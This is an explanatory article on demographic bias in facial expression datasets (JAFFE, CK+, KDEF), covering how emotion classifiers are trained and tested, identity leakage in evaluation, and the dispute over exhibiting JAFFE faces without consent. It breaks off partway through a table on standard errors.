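# Demographic and cultural bias in facial expression datasets, and how emotion classifiers trained on them perform on other populations

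## How emotion classifiers are trained and tested

Facial expression recognition (FER) is the use of a computer program to assign an expression label, such as happy or afraid, to a picture or video of a face. People often call these programs emotion classifiers, though the name slightly overstates what they do. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a review of 167 studies, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) distinguish the expression a face displays from the person's underlying state, such as felt sadness, pain or depression. FER concerns the display, so a program that labels a polite smile "happy" is correct even if the person does not feel happy.

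Developers have built facial expression recognition (FER) into tools that monitor patients and drivers, gauge pupils' attention and measure reactions to advertisements. These tools are used on people who do not appear in the classifiers' training data. Developers trained or tested many classifiers on small datasets such as JAFFE (ten Japanese women), CK+ (mostly young, white and female Americans) and KDEF (seventy white adults in their twenties). The way such a classifier was trained affects its accuracy on other people, and the tests used limit what anyone can know about that accuracy.

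### From a photograph to a label

Li and Deng (2018), in *Deep Facial Expression Recognition*, divide the process into preprocessing, feature learning and classification. Preprocessing starts with a face detector, which finds the face and cuts away the background. Most systems then align the face by locating landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and using them to rotate and scale the picture so that every face sits in roughly the same position. Only detection is indispensable, but alignment can improve accuracy substantially. The preprocessing program in Cha and Kwon's *Facial Emotion Recognition via Fusion of Deep and Handcrafted Features* (2026) converts a colour photograph to grey, finds and crops the face, and shrinks the crop to 64 by 64 pixels, leaving a grid of 4,096 brightness values.

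The program next turns this grid into features, which are numbers that carry information about the expression. Older methods compute them using rules that people designed. In *Facial Expression Recognition with LBP and ORB Features*, Niu, Gao and Guo (2021) cut the face into small patches and count how often particular patterns of light and dark occur in each, which gives 59 numbers per patch. A convolutional neural network learns its own features instead. It slides small grids of weights across the picture, and training adjusts the weights so that they respond to useful edges, folds and shapes. Cha and Kwon combine the two approaches by adding hand-designed features to the network's own, including 17 angles between landmarks, such as the angle at the middle of each eyebrow.

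Classification turns the features into one score for each possible label. With seven labels the scores are z₁ to z₇, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₇))

The label with the highest probability is the program's answer.

An emotion classifier is trained on labeled pictures. For each picture, the training procedure computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over all the pictures. A group that supplies a tenth of the pictures supplies a tenth of the terms in that average, so the network can reach a low average loss while doing badly on that group. The loss also doesn't restrict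 the network to using facial movement. *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) warns that networks trained on raw pixels tend to mix expression up with identity, skin tone and lighting.

Deep networks also need more pictures than most expression datasets hold. Li and Deng describe a common workaround, in which developers first train a network on a large collection for another task, often identifying people, and then continue training it on the expression pictures.

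### Labels, expressions and datasets

The labels usually come from the six basic emotions that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Most datasets add a neutral class, and some add contempt. With seven equally common classes, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Researchers dispute whether people everywhere show and recognise the six emotions in the same way.

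Ekman and Friesen also developed the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes a face by its visible muscle movements without naming an emotion. Each movement is a numbered action unit. The usual combination for happiness is unit 6 (raised cheeks) and unit 12 (lip corners pulled up). The combination for surprise is raised inner and outer brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw. Fear includes all four of those movements, plus lowered brows, tightened eyelids and stretched lips. This overlap helps explain why classifiers often confuse the two. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, found surprise and fear among the most frequently confused pairs when they tested a model on a dataset it had not been trained on.

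Posed expressions are those that subjects, the people photographed for a dataset, make on request, as the ten women in JAFFE did. DISFA instead contains videos of 27 people making spontaneous expressions, which arise by themselves, and it gives the strength of each of twelve action units in every frame.

Datasets also differ in where the pictures come from. In a laboratory dataset, such as JAFFE with its 213 greyscale pictures, the makers control the lighting and head position and know who each subject is. In-the-wild datasets consist of pictures from the internet or films. AffectNet, for example, contains more than a million images found by entering emotion-related words into search engines, and human annotators labelled over 400,000 of them. In-the-wild expressions are not always spontaneous, because people pose for many of the photographs that end up online. Li and Deng list AffectNet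 as a mixture of posed and spontaneous expressions.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Testers leave these pictures out of training and commonly choose them in one of three ways.

In a random split, the tester shuffles all the pictures and sets some aside for testing, often a fifth. JAFFE has about 21 pictures of each woman, so a random split of this size leaves about 17 of each in the training set. The test then measures how well the classifier labels new pictures of people it was trained on. That is reasonable for a device that its owner will train on his or her own face, but it is the wrong test for a camera in a shop, which mostly films people who were not in the training set.

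In a subject-independent test, nobody appears in both the training set and the test set. *A Brief Review of Facial Emotion Recognition Based on Visual Information* describes the usual procedure. Testers divide the subjects into K groups, or folds, train the classifier on all but one, test it on the remaining fold, repeat this until every subject has been tested, and average the results. On CK+, K is commonly 5, 8 or 10, according to Li and Deng. JAFFE is so small that testers usually hold out one woman at a time, in ten rounds. *Local Higher-Order Statistics (LHS)* (2015) reports JAFFE experiments with and without other pictures of the tested woman in the training set, and treats the second type as harder.

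Keeping the same people out of both the training and test sets matters even more for video, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* combines CREMA-D and RAVDESS, two sets of videos in which actors portray emotions, and samples more than 74,000 frames at two per second. A random split would have put some frames in the training set and others taken half a second away in the test set. The benchmark instead used five folds, with each actor in only one. The best of seven models reached 58.06% on six classes, where uniform guessing would give about 17%. The standard deviation across the folds was 6.59 points, so a result from a single group of held-out actors could easily have been several points higher or lower.

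Careless testing can make classifiers seem to perform much better than they do. In *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training, in work on micro-expressions, which are slight facial movements lasting less than about half a second. After they removed the leakage, performance dropped drastically, and some models did about as well as a random classifier.

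Passing a subject-independent test is weak evidence that a classifier will work on other populations. When a tester holds out one JAFFE subject, the classifier has not been trained on her face, but she is another Japanese woman posing the same seven expressions for the same researchers. With in-the-wild datasets, it can be hard to confirm that the training and test images show different people, because identity records may be missing. Georgiou and colleagues could not give the number of subjects in AffectNet, RAF-DB or FER2013. Repeated faces should matter less among tens of thousands of web images than in JAFFE, though celebrities may well recur.

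A cross-dataset test trains a classifier on one dataset and tests it on another. Georgiou and colleagues report that S2D, a recent model, scored 92.21% on the web-image dataset RAF-DB when its developers trained it on other RAF-DB pictures, and 76.16% on the same test when they trained it on AffectNet. The 16-point difference is an estimate of how much the original score depended on training and testing with pictures from the same dataset. The cause of the drop is unclear because the people, cameras, expressions and labelling rules all changed together.

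A single cross-dataset accuracy does not characterise a dataset in general. *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) lists 24 published accuracies for classifiers trained on other datasets and tested on CK+. They range from 38.6% to 93.5%, and the studies used different models, training procedures and source datasets.

### Accuracy as an average over groups

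All three tests usually end in a single percentage, which is an average over whoever happens to be in the test set. Suppose the test pictures fall into n groups that do not overlap, by sex or age for example. Write w for a group's share of the pictures and a for the accuracy on that group. Since the total number of correct answers is the sum of the correct answers in each group, the overall accuracy A is

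A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the shares add up to one.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of the pictures of group 1 and 70% of the pictures of group 2. If the test set is 81% group 1 and 19% group 2, its overall accuracy is 0.81 × 95% + 0.19 × 70% = 90.25%. If it is then used on a population that is 20% group 1 and 80% group 2, its overall accuracy is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 75%. The 15.25-point drop comes entirely from the change in mix, since the classifier's accuracy on each group is the same in both cases.

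The 90.25% total and the 81-to-19 mix are not enough to work out the accuracy on each group. The classifier might be equally accurate on both groups, or it might be perfect on group 1 and right on only 48.7% of the pictures of group 2, since 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × 48.7 gives the same total. The smaller a group's share, the wider the range of accuracies on it that fit a given total. JAFFE has no pictures of men, so any result on it is compatible with any accuracy on men.

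The formula also works with expression classes in place of groups of people. The accuracy on one class is its recall, the share of pictures of that class that the classifier labels correctly, and overall accuracy is the average of the recalls weighted by how common each class is. In-the-wild datasets contain far more happy and neutral faces than others, so a classifier can score well overall while missing many of the fearful and disgusted faces. For example, Jamróz and colleagues report that a model called POSTER++, trained and tested on the web-image dataset ExpW, had an accuracy of 73% but an F1 score of only 0.50. The F1 score here combines recall with precision, the share of pictures given a label that actually belong to that class, and counts every class equally.

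In the worked example, the accuracy on each group stayed fixed when the mix changed. In practice, accuracy within groups often changes too. If the people in the new place also made fainter expressions, and the hypothetical classifier lost ten points on both groups, its accuracy would be 0.20 × 85 + 0.80 × 60 = 65%. The mix would then account for 15.25 points of the 25.25-point fall, and the fainter expressions for the other 10. A cross-dataset test would measure only the total fall.

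A dataset can differ from the people a classifier is later used on, both in who it shows and in what they do with their faces. The make-up of the test set determines how much each group counts toward overall accuracy, while the make-up of the training set influences the accuracy for each group, because a network has few examples to learn from when a group is rare in its training pictures. People told to look angry may also hold stronger and more uniform expressions than people who are angry while waiting in a queue.

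The datasets also differ in what their labels mean. JAFFE's labels record the expression the photographer requested, whereas AffectNet's record what an annotator saw. If a subject tries to look afraid but most viewers see surprise, a classifier that predicts "surprise" is wrong by JAFFE's rule and right by AffectNet's. Jamróz and colleagues conclude from their own tests that the average face for a given emotion varies between datasets, partly because each dataset's makers adopted their own labelling conventions.

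## Who is in JAFFE, CK+ and KDEF, and how each was made

JAFFE, CK+ and KDEF had different purposes. Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba photographed JAFFE, the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset, in 1996 to test a model of visual perception. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh released the Cohn-Kanade set, CK, in 2000 to help others write programs that detect facial expressions, and extended it to CK+ in 2010. Lundqvist, Flykt and Öhman made KDEF, the Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, in Stockholm in 1998. Psychologists use it in experiments on how people perceive faces.

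| | JAFFE | CK+ | KDEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 10 | 123 released, out of 210 recorded | 70 |
| Sex | All women | 69% women among the 210 | 35 women, 35 men |
| Age | No ages in the original study | 18 to 50 among the 210 | 20 to 30, mean 25 |
| Ethnicity | Japanese | Among the 210: 81% Euro-American, 13% African-American, 6% other | White |
| Images | 213 greyscale photographs | 593 video sequences of 10 to 60 frames | 4,900 colour photographs from five angles |
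| What subjects posed | Six basic emotions and neutral | 23 facial displays, six of them based on emotions | Six basic emotions and neutral |
| Labelling | The requested expression, plus ratings by Japanese women on six emotion words | Action units for all 593 sequences, an emotion for 327 | The requested expression |

### JAFFE

Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba (2020), in *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)*, describe an experiment they had presented at a conference in 1998, for which they made the JAFFE pictures. They wanted to know whether a simple model of the brain's visual cortex could predict which expressions look alike to people. The model used Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges of a particular width and direction, roughly as some cells in the visual cortex do. The researchers measured the responses of 18 filters at each of 34 grid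 points on the face, and counted two pictures as similar if the filters responded alike at matching points. They compared these similarities with ones based on people's ratings of the same pictures. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean that both methods put all pairs of pictures in the same order. A control that used only the positions of the points reached 0.37.

The experiment did not require a varied group of people, so the researchers simplified the design by using only Japanese women, both to pose and to rate. Lyons (2021) explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that they chose enough volunteers and poses for a statistically significant comparison, and would have recruited more people for a machine learning dataset.

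Kamachi found the volunteers in the psychology department of Kyushu University. Each woman faced the camera through a semi-reflective plastic sheet, watched her reflection in it and released the shutter herself, so Lyons calls the pictures selfies. Her hair was tied back, and tungsten lamps lit her face evenly. The researchers gave her a Japanese word for each expression and asked for three or four poses of each. They did not coach her, show her an example to copy or train her in the Facial Action Coding System. They also kept nearly every photograph, whereas Paul Ekman had repeatedly sifted the pictures for his older set, *Pictures of Facial Affect*, to find the most typical example of each emotion. One JAFFE subject's anger can therefore look unlike another's, and two happy poses by the same woman can differ noticeably. The original experiment used 219 pictures, but the public version has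 213 because the makers left six out by mistake.

Each file name records the expression the woman was trying to make. The download also includes average ratings, on a five-point scale, of how strongly each picture shows happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear. According to a file in the download, the expressions are "never pure expressions of one emotion". Raters often saw something other than fear in the fear poses. The ratings therefore hold more information than the label, but a developer who wants one correct answer per picture will usually use the label.

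Lyons gives the number of raters as 60, and the makers' web page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, gives it as 62. The manuscript, which describes 92 female students in four groups, probably explains the difference. Two groups of 31, or 62 students, divided the 219 pictures between them and rated all six emotions, while two groups of 15 rated pictures without the fear poses. If the published ratings come from the groups of 31, about 31 women rated each picture, not 60.

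JAFFE has only ten women, so each one has a large influence on the results. Lyons and colleagues found one woman's expressions hard to interpret and left her out of their averages as an outlier. She is still in the public set, and her result makes up about a tenth of the final accuracy in the usual ten-round test.

### CK+

CK was built for computer vision from the start, and its makers directed their subjects much more closely than JAFFE's did. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cohn-Kanade AU-Coded Facial Expression Database*, an experimenter described and demonstrated each of 23 facial displays, and the subject then performed it. The displays were single action units or combinations of them, and six were based on descriptions of typical joy, surprise, anger, fear, disgust and sadness. Two video cameras recorded the subject, one from the front and one from 30 degrees to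 the side. JAFFE volunteers decided for themselves what an angry face was, but CK subjects tried to reproduce the experimenter's version, so some of the uniformity in CK's expressions may come from the demonstration rather than from natural agreement among the subjects.

Each sequence in CK+ starts with a neutral face and ends at the peak of the expression. The original distribution had 486 sequences from 97 people. *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)* (Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, 2010) added 107 sequences and 26 people, for a total of 593 sequences from 123 people. Trained coders recorded the action units in the last frame of every sequence. A second coder repeated about 15% of them, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1).

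Only 327 of the sequences in CK+, from 118 people, have emotion labels. The makers labelled a sequence only if its action units fitted their rules for an emotion. Surprise has 83 sequences, happiness 69, disgust 59, anger 45, sadness 28, fear 25 and contempt 18. A classifier trained on the labelled part therefore has only 25 examples of fear, all performed on instruction. CK+ also has 122 spontaneous smiles, recorded when subjects smiled at the experimenter between tasks. They come from 66 people, 91% of them women, so the share of men is even lower than in the rest of CK+.

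The demographic figures that people usually quote for CK+ describe all 210 adults whom the researchers recorded, but the released set covers only 123 of them. Lucey and colleagues report that the 210 were aged 18 to 50, and that 69% were female, 81% Euro-American, 13% African-American and 6% from other groups. About 40 of the 210 were not Euro-American, so the Euro-American share of the released set could be anywhere from 67%, if it includes all 40, to 100%, if it includes none.

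The Carnegie Mellon page describes the original release in round numbers, as about 100 subjects aged 18 to 30, of whom 65% were female, 15% African-American and 3% Asian or Latino. If those shares hold for the 97 people in that release, about 63 were women, and the 26 people added in 2010 could put the share of women in CK+ anywhere from 51% to 72%. The page also suggests that CK+ is younger than "18 to 50" implies, because if all 97 original subjects were 30 or under, at most 26 of the 123 (21%) can be older. CK+ can fairly be described as mostly young, white and female, but the exact percentages are for a larger group.

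### KDEF

Calvo and Lundqvist (2008), in *Facial expressions of emotion (KDEF)*, describe the subjects as 70 "Caucasian amateur actors", half of them women, aged 20 to 30. Each actor posed the seven expressions in two separate sessions, and the makers photographed every pose from five angles, from full left to full right profile. This produced 70 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 4,900 pictures.

KDEF is effectively much smaller for a classifier than its total number of pictures suggests. It has 23 times as many pictures as JAFFE but only seven times as many people. Only one of the five angles is frontal, which leaves 980 pictures, or 140 for each expression. The second session repeats the same 70 people in the same poses. KDEF's sample is also narrow, though in a different way from those of JAFFE and CK+. It has equal numbers of men and women, but a classifier trained only on KDEF gets no examples of anyone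 over 30 or of anyone who is not white.

Calvo and Lundqvist point out that most studies of emotional faces had used *Pictures of Facial Affect*, which has only five men and six women. A psychologist measuring how quickly people notice a fearful face needs enough different faces to avoid repeating them, and the faces should differ in expression but as little as possible in other ways. KDEF's seventy white adults in their twenties suit that purpose quite well, but their uniformity is a defect in training data for a program that will be used on people of all ages and backgrounds.

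KDEF labels each photo with the expression the subject was asked to pose. Lundqvist, who had helped make the set, and Calvo tested how often other people recognised the intended expression. In their first experiment, 63 students at a Spanish university chose among seven labels, with no limit on viewing time. They identified 97.6% of the happy faces correctly but only 79.3% of the fearful ones. Accuracy would probably be lower on the full set, because the students saw only 40 of the 70 subjects. The researchers left out five people because some of their pictures were damaged or badly exposed, and others because some of their expressions seemed not genuine or "not totally compelling". They also wanted to keep the task to a manageable length. A classifier trained on all of KDEF is therefore also trained on the poses that failed this screening.

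### How small sets became benchmarks

Lyons and Kamachi did not train a classifier in their original experiment. In 1997 Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher visiting the Kyoto institute where Lyons worked, heard Lyons give a talk and proposed training a neural network on the JAFFE pictures. Zhang compared the network's accuracy with how often the raters' judgements matched the requested expressions, and concluded that the network did better than people. Lyons objected that the network had learned from the requested labels, whereas nobody had told the raters what the women were trying to show. He also objected that the same women appeared in both the training and test pictures. In a later study he found that accuracy was significantly lower on women outside the training set.

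Lyons and his colleagues made JAFFE free to other researchers for non-commercial science, and many used it to compare classification programs. By 2007 there were so many of these studies that Lyons questioned, at a conference in Tokyo, whether it was worth tuning programs to such benchmarks. He thought the results were mostly academic exercises and did not lead to usable products.

CK became even more popular. By 2010, according to Lucey and colleagues, researchers had evaluated most of the key recent advances in the field on it, but they had no standard test procedure. Some held out one subject at a time for testing, while others chose random subsets, so two programs could get different scores just because they were tested differently. Many researchers also reported accuracy at recognising emotions, although the original labels recorded only the expression the experimenter had asked for,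 and nobody had checked them. CK+ was partly meant to fix these problems, with revised labels and a recommendation that everyone hold out one subject at a time.

KDEF came to computer science from psychology. Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) used it in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance* to test FaceReader, a commercial program, and DeepFace, an open-source one. They wanted Western pictures that differed from their two Taiwanese sets only in the people shown, and KDEF suited this because its faces are posed and evenly lit against a clean background. From its 4,900 pictures, they used mainly frontal faces and kept only those on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. That left 127 pictures for comparing angry, happy, sad and surprised faces, and no fearful faces passed.

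The three sets attracted developers for similar reasons. They were free, labeled and well lit, and the makers knew which pictures showed the same person, which made subject-independent tests possible. Their popularity then led to further use, because developers of new methods needed published results for comparison, and those results were for JAFFE and CK. These reasons are unrelated to how well ten women or 123 American volunteers represent other people. Researchers also tend to keep and build on the methods that score well, so scores from a narrow group of faces affect which methods survive.

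### Crawford and Paglen's critique of JAFFE

In their 2019 essay *Excavating AI*, the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen use JAFFE as an example to argue that political choices enter every layer of a training set. They identify three layers: the overall classification scheme, the individual classes, and the labelled pictures.

They write that JAFFE was meant to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions in new pictures. In their account, its scheme relies on the assumptions that pictures can show emotions, that there are six emotions plus a neutral state, and that a woman's face has a fixed relationship to what she really feels, which is the same for all ten women. Using the class "neutral" means assuming that a face can be neutral. Labelling a picture "angry" means assuming that it shows an angry expression, when it really shows a woman imitating one in a laboratory.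 They consider each of these assumptions questionable at best.

Lyons calls the account a straw man. He replies that JAFFE was made for the perception experiment, and that he and his colleagues always described the pictures as posed and never claimed that they showed felt emotions or that there are only six emotions. He adds that the raters saw some expression in every "neutral" picture, that no two pictures have identical ratings, and that the accompanying file includes a warning not to treat a label as a pure emotion.

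Lyons is right about the purpose. The original study contains no trained classifier and no recognition rate. The journal *AI & Society* published a version of the essay in 2021 and later removed the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose, as Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021) records. The essay's website still has it. However, Lyons and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their manuscript that their results made it possible to build an automatic expression classifier, and they suggested uses in the design of computer interfaces.

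Much of the critique applies better to JAFFE's later users than to its makers. A developer who trains a seven-way classifier using the file names as labels treats each picture as an example of exactly one expression, and "neutral" as a clean category. The ratings Lyons cites in his defence support Crawford and Paglen's doubts about the neutral category. Lyons concedes that users who have not read the documentation might mistake the labels for emotions. The claim about a fixed link between face and feeling applies more narrowly, to companies that sell a classifier's output as a measure of how people feel.

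Crawford and Paglen present JAFFE as a small early training set, made before developers could collect pictures from the internet in bulk. Lyons answers that ten women were enough for his experiment, and that web pictures would have been useless for it because their lighting, make-up and camera angles were uncontrolled. This is a convincing defence of the experiment, but it also implies that nobody chose the ten women as a suitable sample for training a classifier.

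### The exhibitions and the women's consent

Crawford and Paglen also included more than a hundred JAFFE images in their exhibition *Training Humans*, which ran at the Fondazione Prada's gallery in Milan from September 2019 to February 2020. A second show, *Making Faces*, was part of a Prada fashion event in Paris in January 2020. Paglen, in *Training Humans*, describes the aim as telling the history of the images that computer vision systems use to "recognize" people, which meant taking those images seriously and opening up the systems behind them. The month the Milan show opened, The Art Newspaper (2019) quoted the pair calling for "a substantial reassessment of the ethics of how AI is trained".

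Neither the women nor the makers had agreed to this use. According to Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, the volunteers consented to non-commercial scientific research, and the terms of use allow only limited reproduction in scholarly articles. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research, but Lyons points out that visitors bought tickets and that the museum shop sold a catalogue containing JAFFE pictures. Crawford said that anyone who recognised their own or someone else's face could have it removed, and described this as a form of agency that people normally lack. Lyons replies that consent has to come before the use, and that a later offer to remove a picture cannot replace it.

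Visitors and press photographers at the exhibitions spread the women's pictures across social media and news sites, and the picture agency Getty Images offered for sale a photograph in which one volunteer's face was recognisable. When Lyons told her, she was shocked and dismayed. He persuaded the agency to withdraw the photograph after several days of emails and phone calls, but he could not undo the spread of the pictures elsewhere. The essay's website also used a JAFFE face as its icon, so the face appeared whenever someone shared the link.

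According to Lyons's *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist* (2021), Paglen accused him on Twitter in September 2021 of harassment, of preventing him from showing his work and of wanting to shut down criticism of training data. Lyons replies that he asked Paglen, galleries and publishers to stop using the pictures, always used his own name, and did not interfere with the Milan exhibition, which ran to its end. The public has an interest in seeing what developers train these systems on, and a dataset's makers should not be able to use its terms to block criticism. But Crawford and Paglen could have made their criticism without showing identifiable faces. They covered the faces in some of the ImageNet pictures in their essay, and could have done the same with JAFFE. *AI & Society* eventually removed the figure that raised "copyright and consent concerns" and kept the rest of the argument about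 JAFFE.

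## Too few faces: learning the person instead of the expression

JAFFE shows ten people, KDEF seventy, and the labelled part of CK+ 118. With so few faces, a network can score well by learning how each of those people looks when angry or happy, which does not help it with anyone else. Testing the network on new pictures of the people it was trained on hides this failure. Even when the training and test sets share no people, a test on so few gives an imprecise score.

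### Identity as a shortcut

People's faces can differ at rest by as much as an expression changes them. Suppose a program measures only mouth width, and a smile widens every mouth by 8 pixels. Woman A's mouth is 50 pixels wide at rest and 58 when she smiles. Woman B's is 58 at rest and 66 smiling. A width of 58 therefore means "happy" for A and "neutral" for B.

If the training pictures include both women, a network can get round the conflict by using another feature, such as jaw shape, to tell them apart. It can then apply a cut-off of 54 pixels to faces like A's and 62 to faces like B's, and it will label new pictures of A and B correctly. Woman C, who was not in the training set, has a mouth 55 pixels wide at rest and 63 when she smiles. If her jaw resembles B's, the network labels both her pictures correctly. If it resembles A's, the network labels her happy even at rest, an error that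 a test using only A and B cannot reveal.

In JAFFE, every woman posed every expression, so a network can't predict the label just by recognising her and has to learn her version of each expression. In CK+, identity alone narrows the choice, because the dataset has only 327 labelled sequences from 118 people, an average of fewer than three each. A program that ignored the expression, recognised the person and picked one of that person's known labels at random would get at least 118 of the 327 right on average, or 36%, because someone with k sequences contributes k × 1/k = 1 correct answer. Always answering "surprise", the most common label, would get 25%.

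This trick works when the training set includes pictures from the same video sequences as the test pictures. Developers often take the last three frames of each CK+ sequence, which are nearly identical. If they shuffle all the frames and set a fifth aside for testing, the chance that a test frame's two neighbours are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test frames have an almost identical picture with the same label in the training set, so the network can get the label right by matching pictures. Using one frame per sequence inflates scores less, because a CK+ subject usually has only one sequence for each emotion, and matching the person would lead to the wrong label. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) also found pictures shared between the training and test splits of every dataset it examined, and they generally inflated the scores.

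Networks trained to label expressions can also carry information about identity. *An adversarial learning framework for preserving users' anonymity in face-based emotion recognition* (2020) describes a network that labelled 84% of JAFFE expressions correctly. When the researchers retrained it to identify the woman in each picture, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. They then trained a version to label expressions while making the women hard to identify. Identification fell to 25%, but expression accuracy fell only to 81%, so the expression labels apparently did not depend much on the identity information.

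Differences between people's faces can still make a classifier less accurate on people who weren't in its training data. *Improving Facial Analysis and Performance Driven Animation through Disentangling Identity and Expression* (2015) used a statistical model to separate each CK+ face into a part due to the person and a part due to the expression. Removing the part due to the person improved performance on held-out subjects on average.

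### The JAFFE network that seemed to beat people

Zhang, Lyons and colleagues (1998) describe Zhang's JAFFE network in *Comparison Between Geometry-Based and Gabor-Wavelets-Based Facial Expression Recognition*. As in the original experiment, they measured the responses of 18 Gabor filters at 34 points on the face, which gave 612 numbers per picture. The positions of the points gave another 68. The network, which had seven units in its middle layer, turned these 680 numbers into probabilities for seven labels.

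They divided the pictures at random into ten folds for testing, without keeping each woman's pictures together. They trained each network ten times from different random starting weights, and the average accuracy over the resulting 100 networks was 90.1%. In a longer account of the same experiment, *Feature-Based Facial Expression Recognition*, Zhang (1998) reports an accuracy of 63.5% with the positions alone and 89.6% with the filters alone.

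Each woman posed each expression about three times, so for roughly 99% of the test pictures, the training set contained another picture of the same woman making the same expression. Averaging 100 networks reduces the effect of the random starting weights but does not remove this overlap.

Zhang and colleagues compared the network's 90.1% with the performance of human raters, whose highest-rated emotion matched the one the poser was asked to show in 79.5% of cases. Without the fear pictures, the network reached 92.3%, and a separate group of 30 raters reached 85.6%. Lyons objected at the time that the network had trained on the requested labels and the raters had not. The tasks also differed, because the network chose among seven labels including "neutral" while the raters scored six emotion words. Lyons later reported higher human agreement, at 81% over all poses and 93% without the fear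 poses, which is about the same as the network's 92.3%.

In a follow-up study, *Automatic classification of single facial images* (1999), Lyons, Budynek and Akamatsu used a program that fitted a flexible grid of points to each face, measured Gabor filter responses there, and applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of measurements that best separate the classes. According to Lyons, this simple model equalled or slightly exceeded the accuracy of Zhang's network on women in the training set, so its lower accuracy on other women can't be due to a weaker classifier.

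Modern networks still have this problem. Some convolutional networks correctly label about 96% of pictures of unseen CK+ subjects, but only about half the pictures of an unseen JAFFE woman after training on the other women in that dataset. Nine or fewer women are too few for a network to learn which differences between faces come from the expression and which from the person.

### Testing on new people in CK+

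Lucey and colleagues recommended holding out one CK+ subject at a time, which leaves nearly all of a small dataset for training. This takes 118 rounds for emotions and 123 for action units, because every subject has action unit codes but only 118 have emotion labels.

Their own baseline program had a recall of 100% for happiness, 96% for surprise, 95% for disgust, 84% for contempt, 75% for anger, 68% for sadness and 65% for fear, an average of 83%. It first subtracted the measurements of each subject's neutral frame. In the mouth example, this would turn both women's smiles into the same 8-pixel change, so one rule would fit both. Many real uses would lack this advantage, since a shop camera, for example, has no neutral picture of each customer.

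Later developers followed the recommendation unevenly. The 2015 study that separated identity from expression held out each subject in turn. *Landmark-Aware and Part-based Ensemble Transfer Learning Network for Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) instead sorted the 118 subjects into ten groups by identification number, with all of a person's pictures in one group. That takes ten rounds of training instead of 118, and each round uses about 106 people. Both procedures keep the test person out of training, but Lopes, de Aguiar and colleagues complained in *Facial Expression Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that few works avoided mixing subjects between training and testing. Developers also disagree on whether to include contempt and whether to add the first frames as a neutral class.

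Some studies test on a second dataset to check whether identity matters. *Mutual Information Regularized Identity-aware Facial Expression Recognition in Compressed Video* (2020) trained on CK+ and tested on MMI, another laboratory dataset, because the two have no subjects in common. The classifier therefore could not match test subjects to their own training images, but the recording conditions also changed.

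Subject-independent accuracy can be high. Lopes and colleagues reported 96.76% on CK+, and the much older *Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Real-Time Recognition* reported 93% and 97% on new subjects in two public datasets. CK+ has more people than JAFFE, and its subjects copied an experimenter's demonstrations, so a new subject's expressions are likely to resemble those in the training set.

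Leakage is harder to spot when classifiers can also score high on new people. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026), a paper on gesture recognition, lists unusually high accuracy and nearly error-free results in every class as warning signs. On CK+, a score of 97% could come from leakage or from a sound test, and to tell which, a reader has to find out how the developers split the pictures.

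Developers in other fields still make the same mistake. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined 128 datasets in a widely used archive of time series (measurements recorded over time) and found that 24 were split wrongly for their task. One contains hand movements by five people, and all five appear in both the training and test sets, although the task is to recognise the movements of new people. *Controlla* (2026) describes a sounder procedure for a dataset of emotional expressions. The dataset's developers put all data for each identity in the same split, removed near-duplicates, and then checked that no overlap remained.

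### More people or more pictures

Adding frames is cheaper than recruiting people, but it gives a classifier less information about how people differ. In *How much training data for facial action unit detection?*, Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015) used more than 350,000 video frames of spontaneous facial movement from 80 people, and varied both the number of subjects in training and the number of frames from each. For classifiers that used the appearance of the skin and facial features, performance improved steadily as the number of subjects rose from 8 to 64, whether each subject supplied 450 frames or 3,600. The best results needed many subjects but only 450 frames of each. For classifiers that used only the positions of facial landmarks, adding subjects and frames had mixed effects.

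The test concerned action units, but the reason probably applies to emotion labels too. Another thousand frames of one person show the same jaw, brows and skin. A developer can make thousands of new pictures by rotating, shifting or cropping those in JAFFE, but they will still show only the same ten women.

### How precise is a score from ten people?

Even with a perfect split, the score depends on who happened to be in the dataset. Suppose that a classifier's accuracy varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 15 points. One difficult face is enough to produce that much variation in JAFFE: if nine women score 90% and one scores 40%, the standard deviation is about 16. The standard error estimates how far the average over the people tested typically lies from the average over the whole population they came from. For n people and a standard deviation of s, it is

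SE = s / √n

The table applies this to a measured accuracy of 85%. The last column shows the range within two standard errors of that figure, which contains the true average about 95% of the time.

| People tested | Standard error | Plausible range |
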